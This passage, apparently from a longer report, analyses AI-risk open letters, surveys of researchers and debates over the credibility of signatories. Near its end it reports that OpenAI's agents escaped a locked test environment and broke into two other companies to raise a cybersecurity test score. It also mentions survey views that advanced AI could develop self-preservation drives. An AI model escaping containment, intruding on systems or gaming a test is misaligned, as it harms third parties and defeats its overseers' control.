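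Their worries differed just as widely. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1 per cent chance that it would wipe out humanity. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and was more concerned about fraud, political division and the loss of white-collar jobs. Others mentioned people becoming attached to chatbots, or the low pay of workers who label training data. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

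The study has serious limits, and Struckman and Kupiec state most of them. They wrote it for an MIT course, and it was not peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied, so the sample was self-selected. They also invited a disproportionate number of people from MIT. At least one interviewee, a former Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter. Interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves, which helps accuracy but let them make their reasons sound better.

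Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when critics had already attacked the letter and no company had paused. Some signatories who had been hopeful in March may have recalled expecting little from it. People who disagreed with the text also had a reason to accept an interview, since it let them explain what they had meant. The study therefore shows that some well-qualified signatories rejected the letter's argument, but not what share of all signatories did.

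A signature on the pause letter is fair evidence that the person worried about the pace of AI development and wanted the subject discussed. It is weak evidence that the person favoured a six-month halt, and weaker still that the person feared human extinction. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that signatories weigh up a letter and sign if they agree with it on average. This is a sensible way to decide, but newspapers do not report how much of the letter each signatory agreed with. A legislator who saw a thousand experts demanding a pause, and later learned that Vardi, one of the signatories, disliked nearly every line, would have reason to ask which lines of the next letter its signatories believed.

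The institute accepted part of this at the time. In the FAQ it said that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that it did not expect full consensus. Two prominent signatories had already qualified their support. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, wrote on Twitter that he doubted a six-month pause was the best idea.

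### Objections from researchers the letter cited

The first work cited in the letter's first footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper warned against rushing to build ever larger language models, the systems behind chatbots. It was about the harm these models do through the people and companies that use them, by concentrating power, reproducing discrimination, spreading bad information and consuming energy. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, protested that these risks had never been about AI becoming too powerful.

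The four researchers published a joint reply on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, and had proposed some of them themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

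Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the footnote, made a related complaint. She had argued in her paper that existing AI, without reaching human-level intelligence, could already worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war by influencing people's decisions.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. This does not answer Bender, because the sentence concerns systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and she denied that her paper was about such systems. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the footnote also cites, had no complaint and told Reuters that it was sensible to prepare for unlikely disasters.

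The institute had a better reply to the charge that the letter neglected existing harms. In its FAQ, it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms it took seriously, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for rules against misleading claims about AI. The letter also called for audits and liability, which would apply to existing harms as well. But the pause itself would have changed nothing about GPT-4, which was already on sale, and Gebru criticised it for that.

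The objection about citation probably did the most harm among researchers. Academics constantly disagree about which problems matter most and can respect a colleague who ranks them differently, but accurate citation is one of their field's rules. Several of the cited researchers had objected within days, and even readers who knew nothing about the risks of AI could follow their complaint.

### Speculative and existing harms

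Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a more systematic critique, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the institute that some of AI's main risks concerned misinformation, work and safety, but argued that the letter emphasized a speculative version of each problem over one that was already hurting people.

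On propaganda, they said the hard part had always been getting people to read false stories, not writing them. They thought a more likely problem was that users would trust wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on personal finance and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, they thought GPT-4's results in professional exams were weak evidence that it could do a professional's job. Meanwhile, companies were using artists' pictures without paying them, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. On safety, they accepted that long-term risks deserved thought, but said that worrying about them had diverted resources from security flaws in existing chatbots.

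Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause was the wrong policy. Governments can contain nuclear weapons partly because they are expensive and hard to build. Language models were much cheaper, their cost was falling, and knowledge of how to build them had spread. A compressed model could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a medical assistant and a search engine. They also feared that exaggerating the power of AI would help the companies, by making their products seem more capable and giving them a reason to hide their models from outside researchers.

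In an FAQ published two days later, the institute answered the point about containment. It argued that a pause would affect only the largest training runs, which few companies could carry out, so small models on laptops did not matter. This argument holds as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, but it is weaker once smaller models catch up. On hype, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about AI reaching human level soon, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right.

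AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which weakens the accusation that the letter exaggerated what was coming. This progress does not affect the accusation that the letter overlooked existing harms, because companies had already underpaid those workers and CNET had already published those errors.

### An unrealistic demand

Many people thought the companies would refuse. Fortune (2023) noted on 30 March that six months might be too much to ask of firms that had put billions of dollars into their models, and that nobody from OpenAI had signed. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, drew attention to who would gain. GPT-4 was then the strongest model, so a pause on training anything stronger would mainly hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. Some signatories worked for those rivals. Tegmark told Reuters that the campaign was "not about one company".

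The spending view in the previous section holds that scientists use up some of their authority with each public demand. If that is right, a demand that nobody can meet is a poor use of it. The companies' refusal also makes public how little influence the signatories have over them.

In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said many people in AI had been anxious about its progress but had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and his main aim had been to make it safe for them to speak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, similarly said in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the six months were there "for concreteness", to start a discussion.

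This agrees with what Struckman and Kupiec heard in the spring, so Tegmark was probably not inventing an excuse afterwards. It is harder to reconcile with the FAQ, where the institute had called a pause by the racing companies its "central hope", although one can hope for something without expecting it. The public had read a plain request in urgent language, backed by a threat of government action. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, and politicians allow for this. But scientists have authority partly because people assume they mean what they write. If policymakers learn to discount scientists' demands too, a scientist who does want a pause will find it harder to convince them.

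Hendrycks told AIM that the companies could not have stopped even if they had wanted to, because a firm that paused alone would lose to less scrupulous competitors. He concluded that someone outside the companies must be able to make them all stop together. By that reasoning, the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, was a more serious proposal than its appeal to the companies, which came first and got most of the attention.

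### Attention, the pause and the signatories' standing

The gain in attention is the easiest to document. *Don't Look Up!*, a newsletter from the institute (Jones, 2023), lists responses that refer directly to the letter. Twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on general AI models and a global summit. The leaders of three international standards bodies cited the letter, and senators and witnesses discussed it at a hearing on AI in defence. Researchers who had worked on these risks in relative obscurity went on the radio, including several at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which lists them in its *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

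Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), a press release, credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. But when the letter appeared, ChatGPT had been in public use for four months and GPT-4 was new and widely covered in the press, so some of that conversation would surely have happened anyway. The letter gave it a date, a list of names and a proposal to argue over. The letter also helped its critics. Reuters and Fox Business reported the views of Bender and her colleagues because the letter had cited them.

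The demand for a pause failed. Albergotti wrote in September that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. In the institute's own press release, Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Reiner believed the letter had slowed companies a little but admitted that nobody could know. The institute's signatories seem to have become more careful with the word "pause". According to The Decoder, when the institute published its statement on superintelligence in 2025, Russell said it was not asking for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures.

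Nobody measured how the letter affected the signatories' standing. The polls the institute cited in September asked Americans about AI, its regulation and the companies, not about the scientists. The leading signatories do not appear to have lost standing with policymakers. Bengio wrote that governments had shown "great openness to dialogue", and they later accepted him as chair of the International AI Safety Report.

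Sapiro's three factors place the letter near the critical intellectual, because it pooled a great deal of symbolic capital, appealed more to general values than to special knowledge, and served no party or government. Its independence from private money was less clear. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left on bad terms, was among the best-known signatories. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that his foundation had given the institute about 3.5 million euros in 2021. That made it the largest donor the institute listed. Tegmark said that Musk had no role in the drafting, and no evidence has emerged that he did, but critics had an obvious reason to doubt the institute's motives.

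The letter did the most damage among other researchers. Some found it easier to voice their fears, as Tegmark had intended, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning professor at Oxford who signed, thought that politicians had also become freer to discuss the harms of AI. But the letter deepened a quarrel between people who study future dangers and those who study present ones, although both wanted governments to regulate the same companies. Häggström told AIM that the two groups should unite, since neither was getting what it wanted. The recommendations that Bender and her colleagues had endorsed gave them some common ground. The institute does not seem to have shown these four researchers the draft, and it could have met their objection to the footnote by rewriting one sentence.

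## Whom did the one-sentence extinction statement speak for?

The Center for AI Safety published its statement nine weeks after the pause letter and left out nearly everything that had caused trouble for the letter. The statement has no footnotes for other researchers to dispute, no deadline and no demand that companies could refuse. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories agreed only to this sentence, but campaigners have since cited their names as evidence that the whole field agrees. In surveys, most AI researchers give extinction some probability, but few name it as their greatest worry.

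### A sentence with little to dispute

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, explained to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, why the statement was so short. He said more text would have diluted the message, and "people might object to small details". This had happened with the pause letter, which Moshe Vardi signed while disagreeing with almost every line.

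Leaving out policy also brought in people who had refused to sign the earlier letter. Sam Altman had complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed the statement, which gave no details. Hendrycks hoped the statement would prompt others to think about suitable policies.

The Center chose signatories for their eminence and confirmed each one by email or personal contact, so it avoided the fake signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. Some signatories were eminent in fields other than AI. Meyer asked Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, why he would risk drawing attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. His signature is evidence that he takes early warnings seriously, but it is little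 evidence about AI itself.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the Center wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, which helps explain why it also wanted to create "common knowledge".

### How a list of names can make it safer to speak

Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which is whatever most people know. David Lewis developed the idea in *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge matters wherever people's willingness to act depends on what they expect others to do.

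Imagine a department of ten researchers, six of whom privately fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of the six would say so at a meeting if she could count on three colleagues to support her. Nobody has spoken yet, so each assumes the others are not worried and keeps quiet. Now suppose someone tells each of the six in confidence that six people in the department are worried. Each learns that she has allies, but not whether they know it too, so she still cannot count on their support. If the head of department instead announces the number at a meeting, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. Each of the six can then expect support, so she can speak.

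The Center wanted to do this for a whole field. A researcher who worried in private would read that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were worried too. Because newspapers had printed their names widely, she could assume that her colleagues, reviewers and employer knew this as well. If she then mentioned extinction at a seminar, people could not easily dismiss it as her own odd idea. In its announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the Center said it hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

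Anonymous surveys are less useful for this purpose. The research group AI Impacts had already found in 2022 that 48 per cent of the AI researchers who answered its survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But a worried researcher could not tell from this result which of her colleagues would support her, or whether they had heard of the survey.

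A list of names can show that certain people are worried, but not that they are right to be. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quoted a speaker who blurred the two by taking the statement as proof that the matter was "common knowledge". The list also leaves out everyone who thinks the danger is negligible, so researchers who once underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried might now overestimate the number.

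AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, allowing a rough before-and-after comparison. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the share of respondents who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome had fallen to 38 per cent. The median estimate stayed at 5 per cent. The two famous warnings that spring do not seem to have made researchers more worried in private. They may still have made worried researchers more willing to speak publicly, which was the Center's aim. A proper test would ask researchers, before and after such a statement, how worried they thought their colleagues were. The 2023 survey asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but only about when machines would outperform people at every task.

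### What "risk" and "priority" leave open

Signatories may put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or at 50, and may expect it within ten years or within the next few centuries. Some may fear a system that escapes human control, and others a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could sign just as honestly, since a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is reason enough to act.

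In the statement, "priority" might mean more money for research, licences for developers, a treaty or a ban. Even "mitigating" covers opposite plans. Some people think careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do, and others think nobody should build it. "Alongside" may mean only that AI belongs on the same list as nuclear war, or that it deserves as much effort. The Center for AI Safety chose the stronger reading for its press release headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

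Legislators could learn little from the statement's wording. They could see that hundreds of distinguished people agreed on something, but not whether any two of them would support the same bill.

Some people have read much more into the names. The press release described the signatories as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat, and cites the signatures, Bengio's estimate and the AI Impacts survey, of which only the survey sampled the field.

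### What AI researchers answered in surveys

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15 per cent. Nearly all respondents estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each also received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

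| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

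These answers are not quite consistent. Extinction through loss of control cannot be likelier than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but random differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The wording probably made loss of control easier to picture. The figures show that many researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, but the 5 per cent figure is not a measurement of the risk.

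Sixty-eight per cent of the same respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Thirty-five per cent preferred slower progress and 38 per cent preferred faster. More than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This was the survey result closest to the statement's "global priority", but the survey defined safety research to include work on making AI systems easier to interpret, which many people support for other reasons.

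Critics questioned who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers who had objected to the pause letter, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation, and that she suspected such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. When the survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues reported that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of such machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. The result therefore did not come from campaigners answering in large numbers, but some of the support for it comes from people who had hardly considered the question.

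A self-selected audience can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event answered a version of the second question in the table, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Two more years of progress and a small change in the wording may explain part of the difference.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed responses from about 4 per cent of those invited, or 4,260 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They argued that asking researchers for the odds of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty, so they asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3 per cent named existential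 risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or the loss of jobs (7 per cent).

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to talk of extinction, but the 3 per cent depends on how they sorted the answers. They put worries about controlling AI, superintelligent systems, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment into separate categories. Together with existential risk, these categories account for 12 per cent of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, conceded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI.

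The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts has the better sample because its response rate was more than three times as high and it tried to check who had not replied. The UCL question is closer to one about priorities, though respondents chose what worried them personally rather than what governments should do.

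Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large AI conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that its users could always switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

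About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and someone who holds both might sign the extinction statement or refuse, depending on how they read it.

Field also found that the least worried people knew least about AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that safety researchers should teach such concepts more clearly. This may help, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. With so few respondents, some of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship, the survey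 cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry comes first.

AI has since advanced much faster than the 2023 respondents expected, and opinion may have shifted too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 per cent had preferred slower progress. The questions differed, so comparing the results does not reliably measure the change, but the signatories were probably less unusual among their colleagues in 2026 than when they signed.

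### Why a median and a list can both be right

Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16.2 per cent, the same as for the second question in the table. The two most worried researchers could honestly publish an alarming letter, and the two least worried a reassuring one, but neither letter would represent the group.

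A list of signatories shows that some people hold a view strongly enough to sign their names to it, but not how many refused or were never invited. The extinction statement had several hundred signatories, including politicians and lawyers, whereas AI Impacts found about 20,000 recent authors at just six publications. A survey's median describes the person in the middle, who may not care enough to sign anything. It also hides disagreement, because a group in which everyone answered 5 per cent would have the same median as one whose answers varied widely around 5 per cent.

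Neither shows how likely extinction is. AI researchers know how the systems work, but this does not make them good at forecasting how societies will use AI. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38 per cent.

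The sentence probably spoke for a majority of researchers if it means only that extinction from AI is likely enough to deserve serious attention, since 58 per cent of the 2023 respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. No survey has found majority support for the stronger reading, that governments should treat AI as they treat nuclear war.

### Researchers who disagreed in public

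Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. On the day the statement appeared, LeCun wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, because it did not exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a basic design for a machine as intelligent as a dog.

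Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected to the ranking. He argued that AI would help humanity survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so people who cared about survival should want it to develop faster. LeCun disputed the word "risk", while Ng disputed the word "priority", so a reply to one does not answer the other. Both men also had a stake in the matter, since LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing its models for others to use and had reason to fear strict rules, and Ng invested in AI companies. But many signatories worked for AI companies too.

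Other researchers published their own letters. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, current and former presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI research, answered the pause letter with a milder one describing both benefits and risks. In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter with more than 1,300 signatures calling AI a force for good, not a threat to humanity. In October, LeCun and Ng both signed a statement organised by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, arguing that open access to AI models makes them safer because more people can examine them.

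The BCS letter had more signatures than the extinction statement had at its release, but it received far less attention. Journalists evidently cared more about who signed than how many did. Like the extinction statement, the rival letters show that the field was divided, but not how many people were on each side.

### Present harms and the journal *Nature*

Other critics repeated a complaint they had made about the pause letter, that it drew attention away from present harms. Reporters and legislators have limited time, and human extinction makes a more dramatic story than a biased hiring program. Companies may also prefer to discuss rules for machines that do not exist yet, since rules for existing products would cost them money now. Emily Bender, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, tweeted that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet,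 the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

In the press release, Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the sentence that newspapers printed does not mention them. Meyer added that a danger can affect a whole society without killing everyone, as social media has done. The critics' priorities also have support among researchers. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. This does not show that talk of extinction makes the public care less about such harms, a claim that political scientists have since tested in experiments.

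The journal *Nature* took the critics' side in a June 2023 editorial, under a headline telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues. It also repeated the charge that such warnings help technology companies.

A year later, the philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack is worse than doing several needless tests.

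Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers thought the actual chance was about 1 in 100.

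Price suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 5 per cent, is 500,000 times higher. Even if the respondents overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit. LeCun would need extraordinary confidence to put the risk below that limit when the two scientists who shared his prize disagree with him.

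Price anticipated the objection that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replied that the risk estimates for AI are far from tiny, and that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. His argument therefore depends on their credibility, and would carry no weight if the same warning came from people with no knowledge of AI. Price also has an interest in the subject, because he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

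His principle works well against *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about extinction, because ignoring the danger would require near certainty that it is not real. It is less helpful for deciding how much attention extinction should get compared with present harms. Price recommends that the same community work on both, and notes that decisions about today's AI will limit later choices. He also does not answer Ng, who thinks delay could itself lead to many deaths. If a slower AI industry meant that cures arrived later, too much caution would also do great harm, and nobody has the numbers needed to compare that harm with the risk of extinction.

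### The signatories' standing among their peers

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether signing the statement changed a scientist's standing. The surveys covered researchers' views on AI but not their views of colleagues who signed.

The most famous signatories have continued to receive honours. Hinton and Demis Hassabis both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, and Andrew Barto, who had also signed the pause letter, shared that year's Turing Award. Ng also took Hinton seriously. In June 2023 they recorded a conversation about catastrophic risks and agreed that AI scientists should work towards a consensus, as climate scientists had done.

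Signing did not keep the three men from winning the highest prizes, but they were already famous when they signed, and they won for work done years earlier. The list also included assistant professors, who still depended on colleagues for promotion and grants. Comparing their later careers with those of similar researchers who did not sign would show more about whether signing hurt a researcher's career.

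## What happens to a warning's credibility when AI companies and their staff sign?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, all signed the extinction statement while running companies that were building the technology it warned about. Some readers found the warning more believable as a result, because companies rarely volunteer that their product might cause human extinction, while others suspected it was a sales pitch. The disagreement returned in 2026, when company leaders began asking governments to limit the companies' work.

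### Admission or advertisement

A warning from an AI company can seem believable because its chief executive, unlike a professor, might lose something if investors take fright. American courts use similar reasoning when they make an exception to their usual ban on second-hand testimony for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. VandeHei and Allen (2026) took this view of company warnings in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, after several company leaders asked for limits on the same day. They wrote that businesses have fought such limits since the dawn of capitalism, so the companies must not trust themselves, or each other, to control what they are building.

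Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted this and added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position". A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up may be unable to pay. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, joked that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk", reviving the complaint that such warnings advertise the product.

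Competition makes it hard to tell whether companies sign warnings out of fear or self-interest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem Dan Hendrycks raised when discussing the pause letter, which is that no company can safely slow down alone. A company in this position would ask the government to restrict everyone whether it was frightened or wanted to hold back its rivals. An executive may also have both motives.

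A signature is weaker evidence of concern when more people would sign without believing the warning. Suppose an official thinks an executive is equally likely to be worried or not. If signing costs nothing, perhaps 90 per cent of worried executives and 80 per cent of the others would sign. A signature would then raise the chance that the executive is worried from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. If signing meant giving up a year's revenue, perhaps 40 per cent of worried executives and 5 per cent of the others would sign, and a signature would raise the chance to 89 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the cost of signing matters more than the signatory's fame.

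An observer can look at a company's lobbying as well as what it gave up, because a company may ask for regulation in general while opposing particular bills. Its later conduct matters too, especially if it keeps a promise after doing so goes against its interests.

### The chief executives in 2023

By these tests, the executives' signatures on the extinction statement were weak evidence. Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail attracted them, because it made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they could do later. The executives took some risk of alarming customers and giving future plaintiffs something to quote, but no company had to delay a product or give up revenue.

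OpenAI's lobbying was ambiguous. Two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. But in 2022 OpenAI had argued to European officials that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. Someone could honestly hold both positions if they expected future systems to be far more dangerous than existing ones. The combination also suited OpenAI, since the lighter rules would have applied to what it was already selling.

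The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four Anthropic leaders who signed the statement, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Yet according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark said of those bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed". These reversals show that voluntary restrictions may not last, but they do not prove that the executives who signed never feared extinction.

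Anthropic also refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The refusal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its leaders' signatures in 2023, because it put government business at risk and a rival could profit from it.

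### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton announced his departure from Google in May 2023, after a decade there. When the *New York Times* reported it, he wrote on Twitter that the article implied he had left to criticise the company. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason for leaving.

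By this account, Hinton had been weighing his words because an employee's remarks affect the employer, not because Google had silenced him. Meyer noted that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google. If someone with Hinton's reputation did this, less famous researchers in companies probably do too, so their public silence is weak evidence of what they think.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up less by leaving Google than most people would have, since he was near retirement and had sold a start-up to the company years earlier. His resignation is therefore only modest evidence of sincerity. It mattered more because it removed a reason to shade his views, which a salaried executive still has after signing a letter. He had still helped Google build AI and accepted its money, but after leaving he could call for rules that would hurt the company, or praise it, without anyone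 supposing that his job depended on what he said.

A resignation does not always protect a speaker from suspicion. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention over the following days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon, and Trent reports that he put the chance of such an outcome within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger's agreement might mean that the worry was common inside Anthropic, but it also allowed people who already distrusted the company to see the resignation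 as part of a campaign. To judge between these views, people would need to know how much Coxon gave up in pay and shares.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control the systems, but each company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. They wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

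A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he later said the world might have to pace AI development. Unlike the signatories of 2023, the employees could therefore point to a recent failure.

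The statement had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Amodei signed too, as SiliconANGLE noted, so the statement was not purely a letter from staff to management.

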